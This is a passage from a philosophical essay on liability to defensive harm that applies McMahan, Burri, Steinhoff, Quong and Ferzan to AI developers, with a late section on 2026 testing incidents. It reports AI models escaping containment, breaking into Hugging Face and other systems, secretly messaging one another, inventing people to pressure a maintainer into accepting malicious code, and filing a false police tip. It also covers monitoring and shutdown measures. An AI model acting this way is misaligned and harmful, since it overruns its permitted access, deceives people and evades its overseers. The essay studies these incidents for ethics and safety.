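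The reply works only if the pedestrian has imposed no comparable risk on the driver. McMahan worries that many ordinary activities are risky. Anyone who goes out in public may be carrying a flu virus that could kill a frail stranger, and it sounds absurd to make people liable for living normal lives. A defender of the culpability account could say that neither the driver nor the pedestrian is liable and that each may fight for their life. McMahan rejects this because the driver exposed the pedestrian to a serious risk and she exposed him to nothing comparable. That is true on the afternoon in question, but less obviously true if she drives to work every morning, because her own driving may expose him to a similar risk.

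Bazargan changes the example to remove a related doubt, that a pedestrian who walks near traffic has also taken a risk. His driver passes through a very poor village where cars rarely appear. The driver's chance of hitting someone is small, but much greater than any given villager's chance of being hit. A villager who goes for a walk can't be said to have taken a foreseeable risk, so the responsibility lies with the driver alone.

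### Burri's objection: a line without a reason

In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri (2020) agrees with McMahan that we can distinguish the driver from someone who could not have known, but doubts that the distinction matters in the way he thinks. Instead of the man with the phone, she uses an example from Thomson that has no villain. A homeowner comes home at nine every evening and switches on the hall light. Tonight, by an extraordinary series of coincidences, flipping the switch will cause a flash of lightning in a nearby house and kill his neighbor.

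Foreseeability does not distinguish the driver from the homeowner, whether it means expecting harm or only being able to conceive of it. Both would be rightly surprised to hear of any harm, and freak accidents are always conceivable. A numerical threshold is hard to apply. Suppose an activity counts as risky if an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone. Burri points out that an experienced owner of a gentle dog has no idea whether walking it falls above or below that line. There may not even be a right answer, because the accident rate among experienced owners with gentle dogs in 2018 may differ from the rate among similar owners over the previous ten years, and nothing makes either group the correct one to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

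Burri suggests looking at precautions instead. On her definition, an activity is foreseeably risky if people may engage in it only when they observe certain duties of care. Drivers must learn to drive, slow down in bad weather and stay off the road when they are sleepy. Nobody has to take precautions before switching on a light. She adds that the harm must come from a danger the precautions are meant to guard against, which excludes the motorist with the wired turn signal. It also matters that people can know of the danger. If it turned out that bad breath could cause lung cancer in others, nobody could blame people with bad breath for their past conversations or hold them responsible.

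The line is principled, and the driver is on the wrong side of it. To explain why he should lose his life for that, defenders of the responsibility account often appeal to *luck egalitarianism*, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through sheer bad luck, but not through their own free choices. Otsuka compares a person who engages in a dangerous activity to a gambler who has staked their moral immunity and lost.

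Burri objects that we can hold people to their gambles only if the terms were fair. Suppose the driver has a disability that makes walking painful. She dislikes driving because of the danger, but without a car she would hardly leave the house. The pedestrian loves walking and cycling and has no use for a car. It would be hard to tell the driver that she should have walked.

Suppose instead that everyone in a society has the same abilities and options and drives about equally often. The pedestrian would have made the same choice as the driver, and regularly makes it. The driver is different tonight only because her car failed, and similar bad luck sets the homeowner apart from his neighbor.

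Burri's most original argument is about which rule a society should adopt for the harm that careful driving causes. It could make drivers bear all of that harm, or leave it with whoever happens to suffer it. Under the second rule, walking is slightly riskier, and people who walk have accepted that risk, provided that they know the rule and have decent alternatives. We can't choose between the rules just by holding that people should live with the consequences of their choices, because that leaves open what those consequences should be. Burri anticipates the objection that the second rule would permit drivers to harm people who haven't consented. She replies that it would permit them only to drive carefully, and that somebody has to bear the harm from the accidents that follow. This reply is harder to accept when an accident kills someone than when it breaks a window.

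Burri concludes that an appeal to choice supports the driver's liability only under five conditions. People must have equal opportunities, be able to avoid the gamble without an unreasonable burden, and know that those who take the risk will bear all the harm. There must also be some independent reason for making them bear it, and the risk must not be one that people impose on each other about equally. These conditions don't generally hold in the actual world. Burri also thinks that liability to defensive harm shouldn't depend much on how just a person's society is, so she suggests that it rests on culpability after all.

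Some of this is compatible with McMahan's argument, which applies only when there is no other important difference between the two people. The driver's disability could be such a difference. But real people nearly always differ in ways like that, so the argument would rarely apply. As for the society where everyone drives, a defender can say that liability requires both choosing a risk and causing a threat. The homeowner only caused a threat and the pedestrian only chose risks, while the driver did both. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why doing both should make someone liable to be killed when doing either alone would not, which was Burri's complaint. Frowe's principle about bearing your own costs would explain this, but Burri could reply that it just restates the first of her two rules as a principle.

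### A developer who meets every standard

Imagine a company that trains an AI system to find flaws in industrial software. It follows every safety standard in force, lets outsiders test the system, keeps the test machines off the internet and has staff watching them day and night. The system still escapes, through a hardware fault that nobody knew about, and starts interfering with power stations in a neighboring country. The company tries and fails to stop it, but the neighboring government can stop it with a cyberattack that will wipe the company's servers and destroy years of work.

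On the responsibility account, the company's leaders are liable to that loss. They chose to build the system and knew that such systems can escape control, and either they or the people who depend on the power stations must now bear the harm. Under Burri's definition, they belong in the same category as the driver. The safety standards are a good sign that the work involves duties of care, and an escape is one of the dangers those duties exist to prevent. It makes no difference that nobody knew about this particular fault.

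On the culpability account, the leaders are not liable, but the government could still justify the cyberattack as a lesser evil, because blackouts across a country are far worse than the loss of some servers. It might then owe the company compensation. The two accounts differ more sharply over lethal force. Suppose that only a strike on the building would work, that it would kill the three people who decided to run the system, and that the blackouts would otherwise kill four hospital patients. The strike may well be proportionate if the three are liable to be killed, but if they are not, saving four people hardly seems enough to justify killing three.

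This assumes that the company is blameless. A company can meet every current standard and still be at fault, just as a driver can keep to the speed limit and still drive too fast for fog. If regulators wrote the standards for weaker systems, a careful developer might have to do much more than the standards require.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

Like the careful driver, the careful developer freely chose an activity that carries a known kind of danger and took the precautions that people expect. But McMahan's driver threatens one person, while an AI accident might kill a great many. In his 2011 paper, McMahan makes liability depend partly on the *expected* harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths would then count as much as the certain death of a thousand people. If the chance were one in ten million,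 the expected harm would be a tenth of a death. When the potential harm is huge, the case for force therefore depends almost entirely on the probability, which is what people disagree about most.

McMahan can call the risk of careful driving tiny because insurers and governments have counted the accidents. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI. There have been minor accidents, including the break-ins that Porcaro describes, but no catastrophe from which to work out a rate, and each new system differs from the ones before it. The reference class problem is much worse here than for dog owners. The lack of a record probably counts against the developer, who, unlike the driver, can't say that experience had shown the risk to be too small to worry about. It also makes an attack harder for a government to justify, because the government doesn't know how great the danger is either.

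Potential victims of an AI system have less say over the risk than pedestrians do. McMahan's pedestrian didn't consent to being run over, but she probably benefits from the roads and can vote for the people who set the speed limits. Someone in another country had no vote on the safety standards of the AI company whose system shuts off her power, and she may get little from its products, so it is harder to argue that she has accepted the risk as part of a fair arrangement.

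The developer's liability is easier to defend than the driver's because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas nearly everyone in rich countries drives. Burri's objection about a society where everyone takes the same gamble doesn't apply, and most of the world is in the position of Bazargan's villagers. Most people who run AI companies could also find other rewarding work, so their gamble is much easier to avoid than the disabled driver's. But the United States and China both have frontier programs, and each exposes the other's citizens to the risk of an accident. They are more like McMahan's two drivers than like a driver and a pedestrian. McMahan would still let the threatened driver defend himself, but the verdict depends most heavily on luck in this version of the case. A country with no frontier program could make a stronger claim against a careful foreign laboratory than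 the United States or China could, though it would probably be less able to act on it.

Another difference is that governments and developers can often share the harm, while the pedestrian has to kill or be killed. A government might be able to take its power stations offline for a few days while the company hunts for the escaped system. If McMahan is right about what the pedestrian owes the driver, the government might have to accept that disruption before killing anyone.

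Developers have also never had the warning that Burri thinks they would need. An AI company may expect lawsuits if its system does damage, but there is no agreed rule from which its staff could learn that a foreign state may attack them for an accident they took every care to prevent. Governments could announce such a rule, but they would then have to consider a concern that Burri, citing Lazar, raises about self-defense in general: people might end up worse off if everyone armed themselves against the risks that others take. For governments, arming themselves could mean keeping cyberweapons ready for use against each other's data centers.

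## Good reasons and honest mistakes: the ambulance driver and the frightened resident

The careful driver was out on an ordinary errand, but many AI developers claim to have a much better reason for the risks they take. They say that powerful AI will bring enormous benefits, or that somebody will build it whatever they do, so it had better be somebody careful or on the right side. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an August 2026 essay on the company's website of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him to illustrate the American belief that a race with China has already begun.

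Some invented numbers show how the argument about worse rivals is meant to work. Suppose a reckless company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company builds AI first, with a system that has a 4 percent chance, and the reckless company gives up. The careful company has endangered everyone, but less than the reckless company would have. But if the reckless company speeds up instead, and its own chance rises to 12 percent, the world faces two dangers instead of one. Rendall and colleagues fear something like this because they think trying to build AI first encourages a race to the bottom on safety.

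Even if the careful company is right about its rivals, its own system may still go wrong. Would its good reasons then protect its staff from liability?

### The ambulance driver

McMahan changes his example so that the driver is taking an ambulance to an accident. The ambulance goes out of control through no fault of his, and a pedestrian can save herself only by killing him. Most of us are less sure that he is liable than we were about the man on an errand, because people want ambulances on the road despite the risk.

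McMahan can't find a justification that would explain the difference. Neither driver is justified in the fact-relative sense, because reaching the accident isn't important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian on the way. Both are justified in the evidence-relative sense, because the chance of killing anyone was tiny when they set out. And if a good enough reason did protect a driver, McMahan finds no principled way to say how good it would have to be. He asks about someone taking a child to the doctor, taking a sick dog to the vet, or going to read a paper on self-defense to other philosophers. He therefore tentatively accepts that the ambulance driver is liable too. He adds that a pedestrian with seconds to act would rarely know why a driver was on the road.

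Companies' reasons for building AI vary just as much, from preventing a catastrophe to selling advertisements, and one company may have all of them. A foreign government will struggle to tell which reason decides what the company does, since every company has an interest in giving the noblest one.

Still, reasons may matter even without a sharp line. McMahan himself treats liability as a matter of degree, so that a culpable person is liable to more harm than a blameless one. Similarly, the better someone's reason, the less harm they might be liable to. A government might then be entitled to seize a well-meaning company's servers but not to arrest its directors.

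### The tactical bomber

In another of McMahan's cases, a bomber pilot in a just war is about to destroy a military target near a border. The explosion will also kill civilians in the neutral country on the other side. Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, discusses a version in which a crew of five will save 100 innocent people, who can't be saved any other way, by destroying the target. Five innocent villagers will die as a side effect. The villagers can't escape, but they have an anti-aircraft gun.

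Let us accept that the bombing, unlike the ambulance driver's trip, is justified even when we know exactly whom it will kill. The crew still wrong the villagers, who have done nothing to lose their right to life. But McMahan denies that the crew are liable, on the principle that *justification defeats liability*. He finds it hard to see how doing something morally justified could make people lose their protection against being killed.

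In 2005 McMahan nevertheless thought that the villagers may shoot the plane down, because people don't always have to submit when someone wrongs them for a good reason. Since the crew aren't liable, shooting them down would wrong them too, so the crew may kill the villagers first. He thought outsiders must stay neutral.

Steinhoff, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks the crew are liable because they are about to infringe the villagers' rights, whereas the villagers infringe nobody's rights by living in their village. If the villagers have a right to defend themselves without interference, the crew can't also have a right to stop them. Steinhoff adds that if the crew had kept their right to life, something else would have to explain why the villagers may shoot. One possible explanation is that the villagers may give their own lives extra weight, but McMahan rejects that idea,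 and Steinhoff thinks liability is the only explanation left.

McMahan has since concluded that the villagers may not shoot. Steinhoff replies with a case in which 500 other armed villagers try to protect the five. If they have no right to do so, they become liable by trying, and the crew may kill all 500 to save 100 people. Steinhoff finds this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. However, the example is a better objection to McMahan's new view of the villagers than to his view of the crew, because one can accept that the villagers may resist without holding the crew liable.

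On Steinhoff's view, a person's liability doesn't settle whether anyone may harm them. Suppose Karl is about to slap you out of spite, and his father, a dictator, will kill 100 people if you defend yourself. Karl is liable, but you should let him slap you. Similarly, Steinhoff thinks that people with special ties to the villagers, including their compatriots, may sometimes shoot down the bomber, but neutral outsiders may not. A government could then be justified in defending its own citizens, but not strangers, against a justified attacker.

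### A developer who really does reduce the risk

A company that reduces the total risk of catastrophe will usually be more like the ambulance driver than the bomber crew. The crew's act kills five people but actually saves 100. A company whose system is about to cause a disaster may have made disasters less likely overall, as an ambulance service makes deaths less likely, but it is justified in the fact-relative sense only if its work actually prevents something much worse. If the reckless rival would have failed harmlessly, the company has caused a disaster and prevented nothing, however good the odds looked.

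Even if a company has prevented something worse, it may not be necessary for its own system to cause a disaster. Suppose the company has already driven its rival out of business when a government learns that the company's newest system is about to escape control. Shutting that system down wouldn't bring the rival back, so although the company may have been right to enter the field, this doesn't justify leaving the system on.

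The comparison with the bomber works if a shutdown would give the rival the lead, and the rival would then do far more harm. In that case the company's staff are not liable on McMahan's principle, but they could be on Steinhoff's view. In reply to a critic, however, Steinhoff denies that his view implies that French civilians would have been justified in shooting down Allied planes on D-Day, supposing the Allies' conduct was otherwise clean. This is partly because the invasion benefited the French, whereas the neutral villagers gain nothing from the bombing. A company that saves the whole world from a reckless rival also saves the people it endangers, so they are more like the French than the villagers.

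Suppose the company has excellent but misleading evidence that its rival would do more harm. On McMahan's account its leaders are liable, just as the ambulance driver is. Strawser (2023) holds in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution* that people are liable only if they do something wrong in light of their evidence, so on his view the leaders are not liable. McMahan's view seems harsh here. Two companies could act identically on the same evidence, and only one would be liable, because of what would have happened in a rival's laboratory that neither had seen. But the misled company endangers people without benefiting them, and Strawser needs some other explanation of why they may defend themselves.

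### The frightened resident

One of McMahan's best-known cases also involves a reasonable mistake. On a stormy night, a man's car breaks down in a remote area. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and may be hiding nearby. He knocks at the nearest house to ask for a phone. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife.

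Most people think that the twin may kill the resident if that is the only way to save his own life. McMahan agrees and holds the resident liable, though he admits that the resident may come closer to escaping liability than either of the drivers, since the resident may have had no chance to discover the truth. Unlike the man with the rigged phone, the resident knows that he is about to hurt somebody, so it is up to him to make sure that the person isn't innocent.

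Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, doubts that we see the resident as blameless. Someone who hears that a killer is roaming the neighborhood should lock the door. If he opens it anyway, he shouldn't stab a stranger who has shown no weapon just for matching a description. We may judge the resident liable only because he seems rash. If so, the example doesn't count against the culpability account.

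In a variation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the resident's attack is less rash because the twin's brother murders children and she has a child in the house. On her evidence, she seems morally required to attack. Otsuka's comparison with a losing gambler fits her badly, because gamblers can decline to play, and it seems unfair to make a parent liable to harm for doing what looked like her duty.

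### Quong's account: whose rights does the act assume away?

Jonathan Quong, who also defends the victim's special permission to protect her own life, thinks the resident is liable and the careful driver is not. He asks what would have to be true of the victims for the act to be permissible. In the definition Christie quotes, a person is liable when the evidence-relative permissibility of their act depends on assuming that someone else lacks a moral right, but the other person has that right and so faces a real or apparent threat to it.

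Given the resident's evidence, stabbing the man at the door was permissible only on the assumption that the man had lost his right not to be stabbed. He hadn't, so the resident is liable. Careful driving requires no such assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong thinks the benefits of letting people drive carefully are so large that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. In an abstract for the Aristotelian Society's *The morality of defensive harm*, he argues more generally that our rights against harm depend on what we can reasonably demand of others, not on what their acts will in fact cause.

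One can turn this reasoning against him. If we can't reasonably demand that people give up driving, it is hard to see how we can demand that the resident stand still in front of a man he has every reason to think is a murderer. But if we can't demand that, it seems that the twin never had a right against the attack, and the resident is as innocent as the driver.

Quong's account also depends heavily on which justification a person's evidence supports. Suppose the resident had misleading evidence that the man at the door was drugged and not responsible for his actions. Christie reports that Quong grants the resident would then not be liable. The resident would be relying on the special permission to defend his own life, which doesn't require the man to have lost any rights. The twin might ask why the resident's liability should depend on this difference, since he faces the same knife in both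 cases.

### Which of them a developer resembles

A careful developer who builds AI for ordinary purposes resembles Quong's driver if the benefits make the risks acceptable. If they don't, the developer is more like a man who speeds to get to the movies. Quong thinks the speeding man is liable because his driving could be permissible only if the people he endangers had no right against it. It is hard to tell which driver the developer resembles, because frontier AI has no accident record like that of driving and people also disagree about its benefits.

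A developer who argues that someone worse would otherwise build the AI can admit that everybody has a right not to be endangered. The developer claims that endangering people is the only way to spare them something much worse. This lesser-evil justification doesn't assume that anyone has lost any rights. On Quong's account, a company with good evidence for the argument is therefore not liable, even if the argument is mistaken.

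Some philosophers think that Quong exempts too many people from liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Clark's 2026 objection that people can be liable when they wrongly believe that they have a lesser-evil justification, or when they are wrong about whether their act endangers anyone. A developer could make either mistake.

Christie presses a similar objection with the case of Albert, who sends a runaway trolley down a side track where it will kill Betty. All the evidence suggests that this will save five people on the main track, although they aren't actually in danger. Albert ignores the evidence and acts because he hates Betty. On Quong's account he isn't liable, because his evidence supported the act without any assumption that Betty lacked rights. Christie thinks this is clearly wrong, since Albert believes he is acting impermissibly. The directors of an AI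 company might resemble Albert if they privately thought the argument about worse rivals was nonsense and cared only about money, while the evidence happened to support it. Anyone who thinks such directors should have less protection than sincere ones has a reason to treat culpability as relevant to liability.

The resident's closest counterpart may be an official who orders a strike on a laboratory. If the official kills foreign engineers in the reasonable but mistaken belief that they are liable, the official treats them as having lost a right they still have. McMahan and Quong would then both seem committed to holding the official liable, which would allow others to use force to stop the strike.

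### Cutting safety work to win a race

Suppose a laboratory reasonably believes that a rival is three months away from superintelligence and would use it to dominate everyone else. To get there first, the laboratory skips two months of safety tests. The rival is actually three years away. The laboratory's system then gets out of control and begins to disable hospital equipment.

This mistake would be easy to make. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are often wrong. In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Rendall and colleagues don't think China yet seems bent on racing to superintelligence.

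On McMahan's account, the laboratory's leaders are liable. They knew that skipping tests would increase the danger to others, and the race that was supposed to justify it did not exist. To avoid liability on the culpability account, they must show both that their belief about the rival was reasonable and that skipping the tests was reasonable given that belief. Fear of losing customers wouldn't justify endangering hospital patients even if the rival really were about to win, though fear of conquest might.

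Quong's account gives a less obvious result, because the laboratory fears one group of people and endangers another. The resident attacks the man he fears, believing the man is liable. The laboratory has no evidence that the hospital patients have lost any rights, so it has to rely on a lesser-evil justification. If its evidence supports one, it isn't liable on Quong's account. The laboratory would be more like the resident if it had sabotaged the rival's computers.

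The laboratory also has much more time than the resident. It can look for better intelligence or ask the rival for evidence about its progress. It can also guard its research against theft and prepare defenses in case the rival succeeds, which is like locking the door. If it does none of this before skipping the tests, its mistake probably isn't blameless.

The rival may be partly to blame if it has exaggerated its progress. In one of Quong's cases, which Christie quotes, a man maliciously points an unloaded gun at a woman's head and says he will shoot. Quong holds him liable even though he is harmless, because people have a right not to be threatened in this way. A company that boasts to investors about being close to superintelligence makes a much less direct threat than the gunman, but it should expect to frighten people.

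### Whether two rivals can be liable to each other

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory both skip safety tests because each wrongly believes the other is close to winning. Their untested systems are now about to harm the public in both countries. In McMahan's case of the two drivers, only one car went out of control, but here both systems have. McMahan says that people who take risks are responsible for the consequences unless others contribute through risks of their own. Each laboratory has contributed to the other's haste, so they may share responsibility for both dangers, though that wouldn't necessarily free either from liability.

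The American and Chinese staff can both be liable without contradiction, even though McMahan holds that nobody may defend themselves against a harm to which they are liable. The American staff would be liable to the harm needed to stop the American system, and the Chinese staff to the harm needed to stop the Chinese one, so neither would have a right to resist. A puzzle would arise if each system endangered only the other laboratory's staff. A threat is unjust only if its victims aren't liable to it, so we couldn't tell whether the Americans were liable without first knowing whether the Chinese were, and vice versa. But an AI accident is unlikely to endanger only those people.

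Steinhoff (2012), in *Rights, Liability, and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argues that mutual liability is common in war. Soldiers on the justified side usually kill some bystanders, and he thinks this makes them liable to attack by their enemies, however good their cause. McMahan disagrees because he thinks their justification protects them. The two laboratories had no such justification in the fact-relative sense, because neither was really about to lose a race, so Steinhoff and McMahan could agree that justification does not protect them.

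Even if both laboratories are liable, each government should warn the other side and offer help with a shutdown before it considers force. Before the systems become dangerous, the Americans may be able to slow the Chinese laboratory more simply, by showing it that they are not close, since it is hurrying because it wrongly believes they are.

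## The negligent developer: the AI testing accidents of 2026

A laboratory may skip safety tests deliberately to win a race, but people also omit precautions because they forget them or don't think of the danger. In the second half of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models under test had interfered with other people's computer systems without being told to. Each has since described precautions it could have taken sooner, so these accidents are good cases for asking whether carelessness makes a developer liable to defensive harm.

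### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test environment should have kept the models off the internet, and the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out. On July 9 one of them took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Over the next few days the models ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into OpenAI's own research network.

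OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the activity on July 19, ten days after the first outside break-in. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own models were behind it and said so publicly the next day.

Staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an OpenAI team saw a model reach the internet when it shouldn't have, and found signs that models were leaving messages for one another without permission. On July 4 the models' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they found and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the messages. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI thinks the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than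 a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI responded by quarantining the model mainly responsible, delaying its most advanced training runs and building more isolated test environments. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, uses tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

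On September 20 another research model reached a public chatbot from a training environment that should have been closed. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds in its headline that the company's "kill switch failed". OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). By November a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

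### Accidents with Claude

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July it ran a hacking exercise on several models, including Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

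The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed it on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to test their full capabilities. It calls such choices "common practice" in the field, but admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". AISI is now tightening its control of internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

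Anthropic also had four accidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during hacking exercises after a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. The company disclosed three of these incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 records of past tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds the fourth, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. 北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human.

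On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, which the company considers much less severe. Claude models had run commands on an outside server, obtained data behind a paywall or access control, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and it has notified every agency involved.

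Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 used a tip form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

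### What reasonable care requires

In American and English law, someone who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. Unlike strict liability, negligence depends on what the defendant should have done differently.

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944. Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose monitoring a series of tests costs $50,000, and without monitoring there is a 2 percent chance of a break-in that does $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $100,000, so it is negligent not to monitor.

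Nobody knows the right probability for an AI accident, and it changes with each generation of models. A precaution that seemed excessive in January may have been obviously worth taking by August. This makes it easy to judge developers unfairly in hindsight, when we know what the warning signs meant. But OpenAI's monitoring software already existed, so extending it to these tests would probably have been a small burden compared with the risk. By the end of May, staff also had direct evidence that a model was getting past its restrictions. Hand's formula seems to count against the company even at a fairly low probability.

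AISI could reply that it did what other evaluators did. Hand had dealt with that defense in an earlier case, about two tugboats that lost their barges in a 1928 storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The timing further weakens AISI's position, because its models began to misbehave on July 25, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its own models had broken out of a similar exercise. That gave AISI little time to redesign its testing program, but it may have been enough to suspend it.

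The law provides only part of a standard. Fortune (2026) reports that a California statute, SB 53, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The 2026 accidents fell far below those thresholds. The companies also write the frameworks themselves, so a company can comply easily by promising little. A broken promise is still useful evidence of negligence, because the company itself thought the precaution worth taking.

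OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a stricter standard, under which developers would have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally with a full *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unprecedented behavior. Until such a standard exists, a court or government would have to judge whether a developer took reasonable care by what it knew and which precautions it had available.

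### Ferzan's defense of the culpability account

A developer whom a court would find negligent isn't necessarily liable to defensive harm, especially if only blameworthy people can be liable.

The legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defended that view in *Culpable Aggression* (2012), partly in reply to McMahan. On her account, aggressors lose their protection against defensive force through a culpable choice. Someone who decides to attack an innocent person has brought the response on himself and can't complain about it. The careful driver has made no such decision. He could have avoided being a danger only by not driving, and everybody agrees that he may drive.

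Her account makes a person's most important rights depend on something within their control, which is an advantage over McMahan's. It need not leave people defenseless against non-liable developers, because a government might still be able to justify stopping those developers as a lesser evil.

### Whether we can blame people for what they didn't notice

Ferzan also holds that negligence is not culpable. She and Larry Alexander argued in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that people are culpable only when they choose to impose a risk they are aware of, for reasons that don't justify it. In one of their examples, two parents leave their child in the bath for a moment during a dinner party. They become absorbed in their guests and forget, and the child drowns. When they left the room, they expected to be back at once, so they took only a small risk. After they forgot, nothing in their minds could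 have prompted them to go back. Alexander and Ferzan can't find a moment at which the parents made a culpable choice.

Alexander and Ferzan also object to the idea of a reasonable person who would have noticed the danger, because we have to decide how much this imaginary person knows. If she knows only what the real person had in mind, she will do exactly what the real person did, and if she knows everything, she will never take a risk that turns out badly. They think any point in between is arbitrary. OpenAI's accident raises this problem. Restarting the tests in July looks careless if a reasonable leader would have known what another team saw in May, but otherwise it looks like an ordinary response to a crashed service.

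Many philosophers reply that we can often trace a negligent act to an earlier culpable one. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known the danger if he had read the latest medical journal. If he knew that doctors who don't keep up with research put their patients at risk, we can blame him for not reading the journal.

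Alexander and Ferzan can accept this, but they would blame the doctor only for the risk he was aware of when he put the journal aside, which may have been very small. If he wasn't thinking of his patients at all, we have to look for an even earlier choice, and there may not be one. Another reply, which goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, doesn't require us to find an earlier choice. Hart thought we may hold people responsible for carelessness if they had the normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. On this view the parents are to blame simply because they could have remembered. Alexander and Ferzan would answer that someone can have a general ability to remember without being able to recall a particular thing at the moment he has forgotten it.

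Their argument is more persuasive about parents at a dinner party than about companies. A parent can't appoint somebody else to remember things, but a company can pay people to look for dangers and set rules about who must be told of them. People usually make such arrangements deliberately and know their purpose. If a manager leaves a group of tests unmonitored to save money, realizing that the models might misbehave, she makes a culpable choice even if she later forgets about the tests. But if the monitoring was designed for something else and nobody ever asked whether it should cover these tests, there may have been no culpable choice.

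Ferzan's two positions together have the awkward consequence that a company whose staff never think about safety would have more protection against force than one whose staff think hard about it and take a risk that turns out to be slightly too large. She could reply that people who avoid thinking about a danger usually suspect that it exists, and that they are culpable for looking away. This is a good reply about executives who would rather not know, but it doesn't cover staff who are sincerely oblivious, and a fast-growing industry is bound to have some.

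### More liable, but only by degree

On McMahan's responsibility account, even a careful developer can be liable to defensive harm, so a negligent one certainly can, whether or not negligence is blameworthy. Negligence affects how much harm the developer is liable to and how much trouble a defender must take to spare them.

Suppose the pedestrian can save herself from the runaway car either by killing the driver or by jumping into a ditch and breaking her wrist. If the driver has looked after his car, she should perhaps jump. If a warning light had been on for a month and he kept forgetting to have it checked, it seems less clear that she must break her wrist to spare him. If killing him is her only way to survive, McMahan thinks she may do so whether or not he was careless. Similarly, if two companies helped to cause a threat and a defender could stop it by damaging either company's servers,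 the more careless company should bear the loss.

Among the 2026 accidents, OpenAI's July break-in would create the greatest liability on this account. OpenAI had evidence of the problem and a tool that would have helped, and the intrusion damaged outsiders. Hugging Face could have disabled OpenAI's test machines to stop it without wronging the people in charge of the tests, if nothing milder would have worked. On Ferzan's view, those people would be liable only if one of them had knowingly accepted an unjustified risk. The people most likely to have done so are those who decided what to monitor and those who learned in May that a model had reached the internet. If they understood the danger and let the tests continue, they were reckless and not merely negligent.

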